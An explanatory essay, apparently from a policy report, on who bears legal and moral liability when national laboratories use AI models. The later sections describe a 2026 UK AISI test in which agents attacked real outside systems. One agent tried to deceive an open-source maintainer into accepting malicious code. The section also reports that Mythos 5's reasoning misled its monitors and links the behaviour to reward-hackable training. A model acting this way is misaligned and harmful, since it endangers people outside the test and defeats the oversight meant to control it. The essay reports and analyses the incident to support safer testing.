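If a laboratory promised to keep a model's weights secret and an employee gave a copy to another company, the developer's legal position would depend partly on the form of the agreement. Section 3710a forbids the disclosure of trade secrets that a laboratory obtains from its CRADA partner. A developer that has only signed a memorandum does not get that protection, though other laws may help it.

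One is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and removed from the job. Only the government can prosecute, and the company gets no compensation from the case. The law is aimed at federal officers and employees, so it may not apply to Triad's staff at Los Alamos. The developer might have to sue Triad or the employee instead.

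A developer's secrets could also get out through a Freedom of Information Act request, which anyone can make for a federal agency's records. Those records might include an agreement or a test report. The act's fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information but does not by itself require it to, whereas section 3710a forbids disclosure of a CRADA partner's secrets. If the developer learns of a planned release in time, it can ask a court to block the release, so this is one of the few situations in which a court order could prevent the harm.

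If the government itself reveals a developer's secret, the developer may be able to claim compensation under the Constitution. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about data the chemical company Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay if it takes them by using or revealing them. But Monsanto was protected only for data it had submitted while the law expressly promised confidentiality, because it had no sufficient reason to expect secrecy for the rest.

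A developer should therefore get an express promise of secrecy, such as the one in the CRADA statute, before it delivers anything. A memorandum that disclaims legal effect is much weaker evidence that the developer could rely on the government to keep its information secret. The Court also refused to block the disclosures in advance, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

Copyright law has a similar limit. If a laboratory makes more copies of a model than its licence allows, the developer might claim that the government infringed its copyright. Section 1498 of Title 28 lets a copyright owner sue the United States for damages in the Court of Federal Claims, but it does not provide for an order to stop the copying. The same rule applies when a contractor copies something for the government with the government's authorisation or consent, so Triad would probably be protected from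 a separate copyright suit over copies the Energy Department had approved. If Triad made copies without that approval, the developer could sue it in an ordinary court and ask for an order to stop.

The developer would first have to show that copyright covers the weights. American copyright protects works of human authorship, and a computer calculates the weights automatically during training. The developer's engineers choose the data and the method, but it is unsettled whether those choices make the weights a protected work. Trade-secret law is a safer basis for a claim, provided the weights are still secret.

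Secrecy can also stop a claim early. If the laboratory broke its promise on a classified network, the developer's lawyers might not be allowed to see the logs that prove it, and the government could ask the court to exclude those logs from evidence.

Financial compensation suits some breaches much better than others. If a laboratory leaked an unreleased model, the developer could point to its training costs and expected lost sales. If the laboratory kept the weights safe but used them for a project the developer had forbidden, the developer might have no loss that a court could measure. The developer would want the project stopped, but it would need the laboratory's cooperation because the laboratory would hold the weights.

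## Who is legally liable for harm caused by a model's output?

If a scientist at a US national laboratory relies on a model's wrong answer and someone outside the laboratory gets hurt, the laboratory's private operator is the easiest party to sue. The Energy Department would often reimburse the operator, although the victim usually could not sue the government directly. The developer might also be liable, but courts have only begun to decide whether an AI system legally counts as a product. A legal defence protects companies that build equipment to the government's design, but it would probably not cover the developer of a general-purpose model.

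Suppose a chemist at a contractor-run laboratory asks a model running on the laboratory's own computers how hot a compound can get before it decomposes. The model answers 70°C, but the right figure is 50°C. She doesn't check the answer, and the laboratory ships the compound in an uncooled truck. The cargo reaches 55°C, and a container bursts and injures a passing motorist.

The motorist would bring tort claims, which seek compensation for a wrongful injury and don't require a contract between the two sides. Most tort rules come from state law, so the result could depend on which state the truck was in. No court appears to have decided a case like this, so lawyers would have to argue from rules made for helicopters, charts and road accidents.

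### The claim against the United States

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave limited consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government pay for its employees' negligence where a private person would have to pay under local law. Before suing, the motorist would have to file a claim with the agency, normally within two years. The agency can settle the claim but generally needs the attorney general's approval to pay more than $25,000.

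The main obstacle is that the chemist works for the operator, which is a contractor. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section for the act states that a federal agency "does not include any contractor with the United States", so her mistake is not a federal employee's mistake. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Logue v. United States* (1973), after a federal prisoner died in a county jail. A federal appeals court recounted in *Herman James Carter v. Jack Arthur Harris* that the United States was not liable for the jail staff's conduct because they worked for a contractor.

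Courts make an exception if the government controls the detailed physical performance of a contractor's work. Setting a laboratory's goals and safety rules, as the Energy Department does, is not the same as supervising how a chemist looks up a temperature.

The motorist could instead blame a federal official, such as the one who approved the model for use at the laboratory, but the act's exception for discretionary functions is an obstacle to that claim. The U.S. Code's *Exceptions* section bars claims over an official's use of discretion, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Under the Supreme Court cases *Berkovitz* (1988) and *Gaubert* (1991), a court asks whether the official had a choice and whether that choice was the kind that involves public policy.

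Approving a model probably falls under the exception, because the official has to weigh cost, secrecy and the value of faster research against the risk of errors. The motorist would have a stronger case if a department rule had required the official to confirm that the laboratory checked the model's answers, and the official had signed the form without looking. The exception would not protect the government in that case, because the official would have had no choice about following the rule.

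The motorist would also have to prove that somebody was careless. A private company can be liable for harm from some activities, such as blasting, no matter how careful it was, but the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the act does not allow such claims against the government, according to the LSU Law Center.

The result would be different at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the Energy Department runs itself. A chemist there is a federal employee, and Congress has protected federal employees from personal liability for negligence at work since 1988, so the motorist would have to sue the United States instead. The discretionary exception would be much less of an obstacle to that suit, because copying down a wrong temperature is hardly a policy decision.

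### The claim against the operator

The operator has no such immunity. The motorist would have to show that the chemist, or the operator itself, failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. An employer is normally liable for mistakes its staff make in their work. A jury would ask what a careful chemist would have done, which would probably be to look up the figure in a reference work or test a small sample.

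The operator could be negligent even if the chemist followed its rules, for example if it installed the model without telling staff how often the model gets numbers wrong. A laboratory that knows how often models got Radha and colleagues' fusion calculations wrong would struggle to argue that its staff could rely on an unchecked figure, even in a different field such as chemistry.

Working for the government isn't a sufficient defence, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor, a military contractor, employed a Taliban operative at an American base in Afghanistan, where he set off a bomb in 2016. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly hurt when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

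The Court ruled six to three that federal law did not block the suit, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor allegedly did. Without a federal statute, a contractor ordinarily has a constitutional defence only when the plaintiff sues it for doing exactly what the government requested. The laboratory's operator could use that defence if the Energy Department had ordered it to ship the compound uncooled, but not if the department had only told it to ship the compound safely.

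Justice Alito dissented because he thought such trials would let state juries judge military decisions in a war zone. That concern hardly applies to a case about a truck on an American road, but a trial about secret weapons work might raise a similar one.

Congress can protect laboratory contractors from liability, and the Supreme Court has cited a law that does so for contractors carrying out atomic weapons tests. There appears to be no equivalent law for mistakes made with AI.

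If the motorist wins a judgment against the operator, the government will probably pay it. An Energy Department clause, *Insurance—Litigation and Claims* (2013), commits the department to reimburse the operator for liabilities to other people that the operator's insurance does not cover, including reasonable legal costs. The department's *Contract clause* rule requires this commitment in every contract for managing and operating a laboratory. If the department refused to reimburse the operator, the operator would still owe the motorist the money.

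The department will not reimburse liabilities caused by managers' wilful misconduct, lack of good faith or failure to use prudent business judgment. The chemist's mistake would not normally trigger this exclusion unless she counts as a manager under the contract. But if senior managers had read a warning about the model's figures and cancelled the checks to save time, the department could refuse to pay. The business-judgment test applies to nonprofit operators only if their contract specifically includes it.

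The operator must pay punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, unless the conduct resulted from following the contract's specific terms or the department's written instructions. The operator may buy insurance, at its own expense, against costs the department won't cover.

### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

The motorist has two kinds of claim against the developer. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that the developer trained or tested the model carelessly, or gave too little warning. The developer would reply that any chemist knows to check such a figure. In many states a jury can divide the blame, so both the developer and the operator might have to pay.

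In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled this way partly because OpenAI had warned users that the system could make mistakes and the host had not shown negligence. But this was a defamation case in which the journalist had not believed the answer, whereas the chemist believed hers and the motorist never saw a warning.

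The second claim is product liability. In most states, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries without proof that it was careless, although courts often judge a design by whether a reasonable, safer alternative existed. The developer could first argue that the model's answer is information, which is not a product.

Older cases differ on whether published information counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products, because pilots use charts as technical tools, much like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A decomposition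 temperature from a model looks more like a reading from a chart than an idea in a book.

The best-known recent ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued over the death of her son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily. Early in the case, a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims about defects in the app go ahead, but not those about the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

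*Garcia* therefore does not establish that every false answer is a defective product. The motorist would have a better argument against the model's design, for example that it states invented figures as confidently as known ones, than against the sentence about 70°C. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a wrong number counts as a product defect.

The developer has other arguments if the laboratory holds the weights. If the laboratory fine-tuned the model on its own reports, the developer could argue that this caused the error. Both sides could test this by asking the original and fine-tuned models the chemist's question many times, because a model's answers vary. If the developer had supplied the weights free for joint research, a court would also have to decide whether that counted as commercially supplying a product.

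### The government contractor defence

A developer that supplies the government might try to use a defence from the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, since water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded the father $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict.

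The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if three things are true:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions ensure that a government officer considered the feature that caused the harm. Congress has protected the government from suits over such choices. If victims could sue the supplier instead, the supplier would raise its prices and the government would end up paying.

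The Court gave two examples that fit AI models well. If an official orders a stock helicopter by its model number, the government has shown no particular interest in which way the hatch opens, so the manufacturer gets no defence. The supplier of an air conditioner also normally gets no defence if the government specified only the cooling capacity and the unit lacks a safety feature that state law requires.

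| What the government ordered | Are the specifications precise enough? | Would the defence cover the wrong temperature? |
|---|---|---|
| A general model, by name | Probably not; it resembles the stock helicopter | Probably not |
| A model that gets 95 per cent of a set of chemistry questions right | For overall accuracy, perhaps, but not for how the model handles an unknown figure; it resembles the air conditioner | Probably not |
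| A version without refusals, built to a detailed design that officials approved | Yes, for the missing refusals | No, though it might cover harm that the missing refusals caused |

A general model therefore does not easily meet the first condition. The developer chose the training data and method, and no official considered how the model should answer if asked for a decomposition temperature it had not learned. The condition requires approval by the United States, so the operator's approval would not be enough.

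A developer can easily meet the second condition, but meeting it proves little. If the order was for "o3" and the developer delivered o3, the product matched the order even if it gave a wrong temperature. A developer with a 95 per cent target could also argue that the government had accepted errors in the other 5 per cent, but accepting some errors is different from approving a design that presents guesses as facts.

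Whether the defence reaches beyond military equipment is also uncertain. Justice Brennan warned in dissent that it could cover anything the government has made to order, even old mail cars, and appeals courts have since disagreed on the point. A model for nuclear weapons research is easier to class as military equipment than one for climate research. No court appears to have applied the defence to a language model.

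### Why disclosure matters

The third condition gives a developer a reason to disclose dangers it knows about. Suppose its own tests had shown that the model often overstates the temperatures at which compounds of this type decompose. If the developer withheld those results, it would lose the defence even if officials had approved every detail of the design. The Supreme Court added this condition because a supplier might otherwise hide a danger to avoid losing the contract.

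The developer has to warn the government as well as the people who use the model. A note to the operator's computing staff might not count as a warning to the United States, so a developer would be wise to notify a responsible federal official too. If CAISI had already found the fault, the developer could argue that the government knew. A court would then have to decide whether one agency's knowledge counts when another agency is using the model.

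Disclosure can also help with the first condition. In a later case, Judge Newman wrote for a federal appeals court that buying replacement parts with a known design defect could count as government approval, even though officials had not considered the defect when the part was first designed. A developer might make the same argument if the Energy Department ordered another copy of the model after receiving a full report on the faulty temperatures. The developer would still have to persuade a court that buying a general commercial product can count as approval.

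A weakness of the rule is that it depends on what the supplier actually knew. Brennan objected that a supplier could escape liability for an obvious defect "so long as the contractor missed it". A developer that ran fewer tests would have fewer dangers to disclose. A written warning could also hurt the developer in court, since the motorist's lawyers could use it to show that the developer knew about the fault. A general model probably fails the first condition anyway, so the stronger reason to disclose is that the laboratory might then check the figure and prevent the accident.

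### Who can promise to pay?

A developer might ask the government for an indemnity, a promise to pay the developer's losses if someone sues. Federal officials usually cannot offer an unlimited one. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to commit the government to payments before Congress has appropriated the money, or beyond the amount appropriated, unless another law allows it. An open-ended indemnity could break this rule as soon as an official signs it, because nobody knows in advance what an accident will cost.

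The operator's reimbursement clause avoids the problem by limiting the government's promise to appropriated funds. Under the clause, nothing in the contract should be read as implying that Congress will provide more later. A developer could ask for an indemnity with a similar limit or a fixed maximum, but the department would need legal authority and money for it.

A developer also cannot count on a court to find that the government made an unwritten promise to cover its liability. Two companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military asked the government to cover what veterans' lawsuits had cost them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected their claim and cited the Anti-Deficiency Act as one reason to doubt that officials had made such a promise.

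Under a CRADA, the contract for joint research, the company gives the indemnity instead. The template agreement in the Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016) requires the company to indemnify the government and the operator when a product, process or service derived from the joint work injures someone. The clause covers products that the company, or someone acting for it, makes, uses or sells, but excludes liability that results from negligence by the government or the operator. GAIN's *Stevenson-Wydler Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2014), an earlier template, has the same clause.

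This clause would probably not make the developer cover the operator's liability to the motorist. The laboratory was using the model for its own work, and under the clause neither the government nor the operator counts as the developer's licensee merely because of the rights it keeps. The chemist's negligence is another reason the developer would probably not have to pay. But suppose the developer turned the joint research into a commercial chemistry assistant and a customer's container burst. If the customer's neighbours sued the laboratory, the developer would have to pay unless the laboratory or the government had been at fault.

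The company must get prompt notice of any claim and a chance to take part in the defence, and normally nobody can settle at its expense without its consent. The department also allows an alternative clause under which the company agrees to "hold harmless" the government and the operator. The model agreement has no matching promise to protect the company. It rules out some kinds of damages between the parties, but it cannot bar the motorist's claim because she never signed it.

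The Price-Anderson Act is a large exception to the usual limits on indemnities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear hazards indemnity agreement* (2016), the Energy Department uses the act to protect its contractors against public claims and normally does not require them to insure against those claims. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Contractual Actions* part limits this protection to contracts for work that risks a nuclear incident or a precautionary evacuation.

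A nuclear incident is one in which the hazardous properties of nuclear material cause the harm. The motorist's injury does not qualify, even if the compound was meant for a nuclear weapon, because an ordinary chemical burst the container. If plutonium had escaped and made her ill, the act would probably apply. The act covers other people who may be liable as well as the contractor that signed the agreement, so it might protect the developer too.

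Public Law 85-804 lets some agencies grant indemnities for unusually hazardous work that supports national defence. A developer could ask for one before delivering a model to a weapons laboratory, but officials would have to specifically approve it. For most other work, the developer would have to rely on insurance and its own money.

### If the model runs on the developer's servers

If the chemist had sent the same question to the developer's data centre, the claims against the government and the operator would hardly change, because she would still be the operator's employee and would still have failed to check the figure. The claim against the developer could become stronger or weaker.

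When the developer hosts the model, a negligence claim against it would be stronger if it had learned of the fault and done nothing, because it could have corrected the model itself. When the laboratory holds the weights, the developer can only warn the laboratory and send a new version, so a court might expect less of it. The developer could still be negligent if it fixed the fault for its public customers and never told the laboratory.

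The developer would also gain the argument that remote access is more like a service than a product, and strict product liability does not usually cover services. But the company in *Garcia* ran its chatbot remotely, and the judge still allowed part of the product claim, so the location of the weights will not necessarily settle whether product liability applies.

The laboratory's fixed copy of the model would make some evidence easier to find, because experts could repeat the question that led to the harm. The developer might have a record of the original question and answer, unless it had agreed not to keep one, but it might since have replaced the model. If the laboratory's copy were on a classified network, secrecy might keep the test out of court.

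With early access, the model's intended purpose also matters. If the developer had supplied an unreleased model only for safety testing, it could argue that nobody should have used the model's answers to plan a shipment. That would count heavily against the operator, but it would not excuse the developer from warning about a danger it knew of, especially if it could see from the queries that the chemist was using the model for real work.

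Some developers require customers to indemnify them under their ordinary terms. If a federal agency had bought the service, the Anti-Deficiency Act would usually make that term unenforceable against the government.

### The position in Britain

British law would also start with negligence. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private employer would be. It has no general exception for discretionary functions, although courts are reluctant to judge policy decisions. UK AISI is part of a government department, so a person injured by an employee's mistake there could sue the government. If an independent contractor made the mistake, the victim would usually have to sue the contractor. Strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to "goods", and it is doubtful whether that includes a model used over the internet.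 Weights delivered on a drive might be slightly more likely to count as goods, but no British court appears to have decided either point. In 2025 the Law Commission began a review of product liability that includes AI. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it does not apply in Great Britain.

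## How should responsibility for outputs be divided?

Responsibility for a model's output should depend on what each party controls and knows. The developer should be responsible for the training and for the faults it knows about, and the laboratory for how its staff use and check the model. A laboratory that holds the weights should also be responsible for monitoring the model, updating it and switching it off. A British test that went wrong in July 2026 is a good case for examining this principle, because the testers and two developers all had some power to prevent what happened.

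### Causing a harm, being to blame and having a duty

Legal liability determines who has to pay, which is a narrower question than who should have acted differently. In the earlier example, a chemist trusted a wrong temperature from a model, and a motorist was hurt when the container burst. The developer's engineers, the chemist and the truck driver all helped cause the injury. But a person is to blame only if they could have acted otherwise and either knew of the danger or should have known. Nobody had told the driver that heat was a danger, so he is not to blame.

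A duty can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The Energy Department might have to reimburse the operator for the motorist's compensation even though no official made a mistake. If the developer could not have discovered the fault before the accident, it is not to blame, but it must warn every other laboratory that uses the model once it learns of the fault.

### Who controls what

A party is responsible for a harm to the extent that it could have prevented the harm and knew, or should have found out, that the harm might happen. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could escape responsibility by not testing its models. How hard a party has to look depends on how bad the harm could be and how easy it is to check. A chemist has more reason to look up a figure before sending a reactive compound down a public road than when drafting a lecture.

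Shares of responsibility do not have to add up to 100 per cent. If a developer hid a fault and a chemist skipped a check that her laboratory required, each failed in a separate duty, and neither is less responsible because the other also failed. A jury may divide the compensation by percentages, but only because there is a single sum to pay.

In the table, the agency is the government department that pays for the work.

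| What went wrong | Developer | Operator | Individual scientist | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training left a defect | Main duty: test for it, repair it and warn users | Pass on warnings and try the model on the laboratory's own kind of work | Report the errors she notices | Tell the developer what government testers find |
| Someone removed the safeguards | If it prepared that version, decide who gets it and on what conditions | Main duty during use: confine the model and watch it | Keep to the agreed test | Show why the work needs it |
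| Fine-tuning introduced a fault | Main duty if it did the fine-tuning; otherwise explain known side effects | Main duty if the laboratory did it: test the model again afterwards | Choose suitable training examples | Decide whether secret data may go into the weights |
| Nobody checked the answer properly | Give honest error rates | Main duty: provide experts, time and rules on what to check | Check what she can and say what she could not | Avoid deadlines that leave no time for checking |
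| Someone acted on a wrong answer | Little, unless it knew of the use or approved it | Main duty for decisions inside the laboratory | State how reliable the result is | Main duty for decisions about policy and weapons |

Some of these duties depend on the kind of access. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has a duty to use its control over the model as far as its contract allows. If the developer supplies a version with weakened safeguards, the testers usually decide what to connect it to, so they are mostly responsible for confining it. If the model runs in a government cloud, the agency and the cloud company take over the monitoring, and the developer has to supply corrected versions. If the laboratory holds the weights itself, it has to do all the monitoring and updating.

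The developer is always responsible for the training, because it alone chose the data and the method. When the laboratory holds the weights, it controls its copy of the model but doesn't know how the developer trained it, and the developer can't see how the laboratory uses the copy. Both therefore have a stronger duty to share information than they would if the model ran on the developer's servers.

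### The UK AISI incident

In late July 2026 UK AISI was comparing two practice networks that it uses to test how well AI agents can hack. It did 122 test runs with seven models. In each run an agent had to work by itself over many steps to find a protected piece of data in the network. UK AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. It also ran the models without the developers' classifiers against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, both choices were common practice in tests of frontier models.

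In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. UK AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

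UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, although some of the actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented something worse. People who had not agreed to a test had to defend themselves against it, which wronged them even if it did no lasting damage.

UK AISI accepted a good deal of responsibility. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no dedicated monitoring of tests in progress, so it learned of the activity only when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. It then contained the agents within about an hour. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks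 by AI agents*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported a warning from the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

There were also faults in the task. UK AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so this mistake can't be the whole explanation.

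OpenAI (2026) stressed that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use and promised to review how it handles requests for weaker safeguards or internet access. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* reported that, by OpenAI's account, the instructions had forbidden both of its model's actions. OpenAI itself was less definite, writing that the instructions named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

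Anthropic at first thanked UK AISI and called for a wider discussion of safe testing. It accepted more of the fault in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. There it discussed this incident together with three others, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that an outside company had set up. It attributed them to poor operational security and to its models' biased reasoning and willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

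### How far the model was at fault

Later experiments support assigning part of the responsibility to the training. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations at UK AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

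Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record of the incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of its replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The conditions were similar, so most of the difference probably comes from how the developers trained the models. UK AISI had an interest in finding fault with the model because critics were also examining its own set-up. Anthropic had the opposite interest but still published this result.

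Anthropic suspects that defective training exercises contributed, especially those that a model could pass by cheating or could not pass honestly. In April it had frozen changes to its exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. It repaired them, but later admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms. To test its suspicion, it trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. That model attacked simulated outside systems, and none of the company's public models behaved as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

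### Who could have prevented it

| Party | What it knew or could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The internet was open, the classifiers were off and models were improving quickly | Restrict the internet, watch the runs, state the limits and check that the task had a solution |
| Anthropic | It had seen milder forms of the behaviour in its models | Improve the training, warn testers and set conditions for weaker safeguards |
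| OpenAI | Its own agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July | Warn testers and set conditions for weaker safeguards |
| The maintainer | Nothing about the test | Refuse the code |

UK AISI had the most direct control. It employs its own testers, so it was both operator and agency. Tight limits on internet access would probably have prevented all 19 actions, whatever was wrong with the models. UK AISI had the authority to set such limits and also the means, since it wrote that it already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber testing, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

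The developers had less control over the test but could decide whether to allow it and on what terms. Anthropic now asks outside testers who run its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to keep the models off the internet by default, watch each run as it happens and confirm that every task has a solution. It could have asked for these precautions before July. Ticong reported Anthropic's later refusal over Mythos 5.1, but no public evidence links that refusal to the July incident.

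It is less clear whether the developers could have stopped the agents during the test. OpenAI evidently did not notice the incident itself, since it learned of it from UK AISI on 3 August. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. If so, the company had useful monitoring that nobody applied to this test. There may have been a good reason, since testers often want to keep their questions from developers. But testers who ask for that privacy have to monitor the agents themselves.

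Commentators disagreed about whom to blame. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI's dangers, told reporters that Anthropic "does not have as good a handle on their models as they think". The software developer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that UK AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison (2026)). Both can be right, because Anthropic controlled the training and UK AISI controlled the network.

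### Three objections

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. The July incident poses the same problem. UK AISI opened the network and set the task, the developers trained the models, and the tests ran without classifiers, as both had agreed. Each could argue that its own contribution would have been harmless without the others.

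Thompson held individuals responsible for what they contributed, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was not their fault. He rejected the ideas that the person at the top should take all the blame and that everyone in the organisation shares it. On his view, adding more contributors does not reduce anyone's responsibility. It is still hard to establish afterwards who contributed what, especially on a classified network. An agreement can make this easier by naming in advance, for example, the person who approves internet access and the person who can stop a run.

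The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*, that when a machine learns, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict what it will do, so neither controls it enough to deserve the blame. The British case provides evidence for this. UK AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe. After studying similar incidents in other tests, one of which also involved Mythos 5, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour on this scale.

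But people can be responsible for a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act. A dog's owner has to keep it on a lead even without knowing whom it will bite. Similarly, people could foresee that an agent built for hacking might attack something on an open network without predicting that it would deceive a maintainer. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

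Matthias's objection still applies when a model does something new and nobody has been careless. Then nobody is to blame, but someone should still repair the harm, and the agreement can assign that duty before the test begins. Novelty is a much weaker excuse the next time, and after August 2026 a tester could hardly call this sort of behaviour unforeseeable.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. She compared the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control.

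Suppose a chemist at a laboratory has to approve 200 of a model's answers in an eight-hour day. She has less than two and a half minutes for each, so her signature is poor evidence that she could have caught a mistake. Most of the responsibility then belongs to the managers who set the pace. She should be held responsible for a missed error only if she had the time and expertise to find it and the authority to reject the answer.

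Elish's pattern does not fit the July incident well. UK AISI published the faults in its own set-up and did not blame an individual tester. The maintainer, the person closest to the worst attack, was not blamed either, but had to provide a protection the testers had left out.

### Does a developer share responsibility for weapons?

In the chemist's case the harm came from a mistake. In weapons research, a model that works perfectly may contribute to harm, and the developer may know it. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the national laboratories, it wrote that its support for their nuclear security work was critical, so it cannot claim to have supplied a general tool without knowing about this use.

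One view is that a developer that knowingly supplies a model for weapons research shares responsibility for what the weapons do, because it chooses to help and could refuse. The usual reply is that the laboratory would otherwise use another company's model or an open-weight one. That may mean the developer's help makes little difference, but it doesn't excuse the choice. If it did, no supplier with a competitor would be responsible for how its products are used.

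The opposite view is that a lawful and accountable government carries the responsibility. As with contracts that allow any lawful use, the reasoning is that officials answer to the public and the developer does not. Officials also know far more about the threats the country faces. If every supplier could veto the uses it disliked, private companies would end up making defence policy. However, a lawful use can still be wrong, and the argument is weakest for secret work because voters cannot judge a project they have never heard of.

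Complicity means sharing in a wrong, so much of the disagreement is about the weapons themselves. Someone who believes that nuclear deterrence prevents wars will see little wrong in helping Los Alamos keep its weapons working, while someone who believes that threatening to destroy cities is always wrong will consider the developer complicit even if nobody ever uses the weapons. How much the developer knows and controls cannot settle that dispute, but it helps to show how large the developer's share of responsibility would be if the work were wrong.

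The government would bear the largest share of responsibility, because it decides whether to build, keep or use a weapon. The developer's share would depend on how specific its help was. A general model that helps a physicist write simulation code contributes little to any particular weapon, while a model the developer had fine-tuned to design warheads would contribute much more. Purpose matters too, since helping to make a weapon safer to handle is easier to defend than helping to make it more destructive.

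OpenAI's promise to review nuclear uses raises its share of responsibility for any project its reviewers approve, because they learn what the project is for and may be able to object. If they approved a plan to make weapon components cheaper, OpenAI could not later claim it didn't know about the work. If the reviewers can only give advice, the company learns more about the project but gains hardly any more control over it.

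A company that delivers weights to a nuclear weapons laboratory already knows roughly what scientists may do with them, so choosing not to learn more is a poor excuse for avoiding responsibility. A developer that promises to review projects also takes on a duty to do so, because laboratory managers might examine a project less carefully if they think the developer has already examined it. Breaking that promise may therefore do more harm than never offering a review.

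### What each side should do

The developer should give the laboratory a list of the model's known faults and keep it up to date. The list should cover strange behaviour as well as wrong answers, and it should recommend precautions. Anthropic had described milder forms of Mythos 5's faults in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. But a tester could read that a model is sometimes reckless and still not realise that the model should be run on a closed network.

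Both sides should record which version they used and how they set it up. These records should treat Mythos 5 with its classifiers and Mythos 5 without them as different systems, and do the same for an agent with internet access and one without. Good records also help people find faults they missed at the time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three break-ins. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in records the first search had missed, and widened the search to roughly 481 million. A laboratory that holds the weights would have to keep and search such records itself.

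Experts should check answers in proportion to what could go wrong. A physicist should independently calculate any figure that matters to a weapon's safety, while a summary of published papers may need only a quick reading. Having a second model check the answers is not enough. Anthropic tested monitors that read another model's reasoning after the fact, and found that the monitors would have missed Mythos 5's earlier break-in because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the setting as a simulation.

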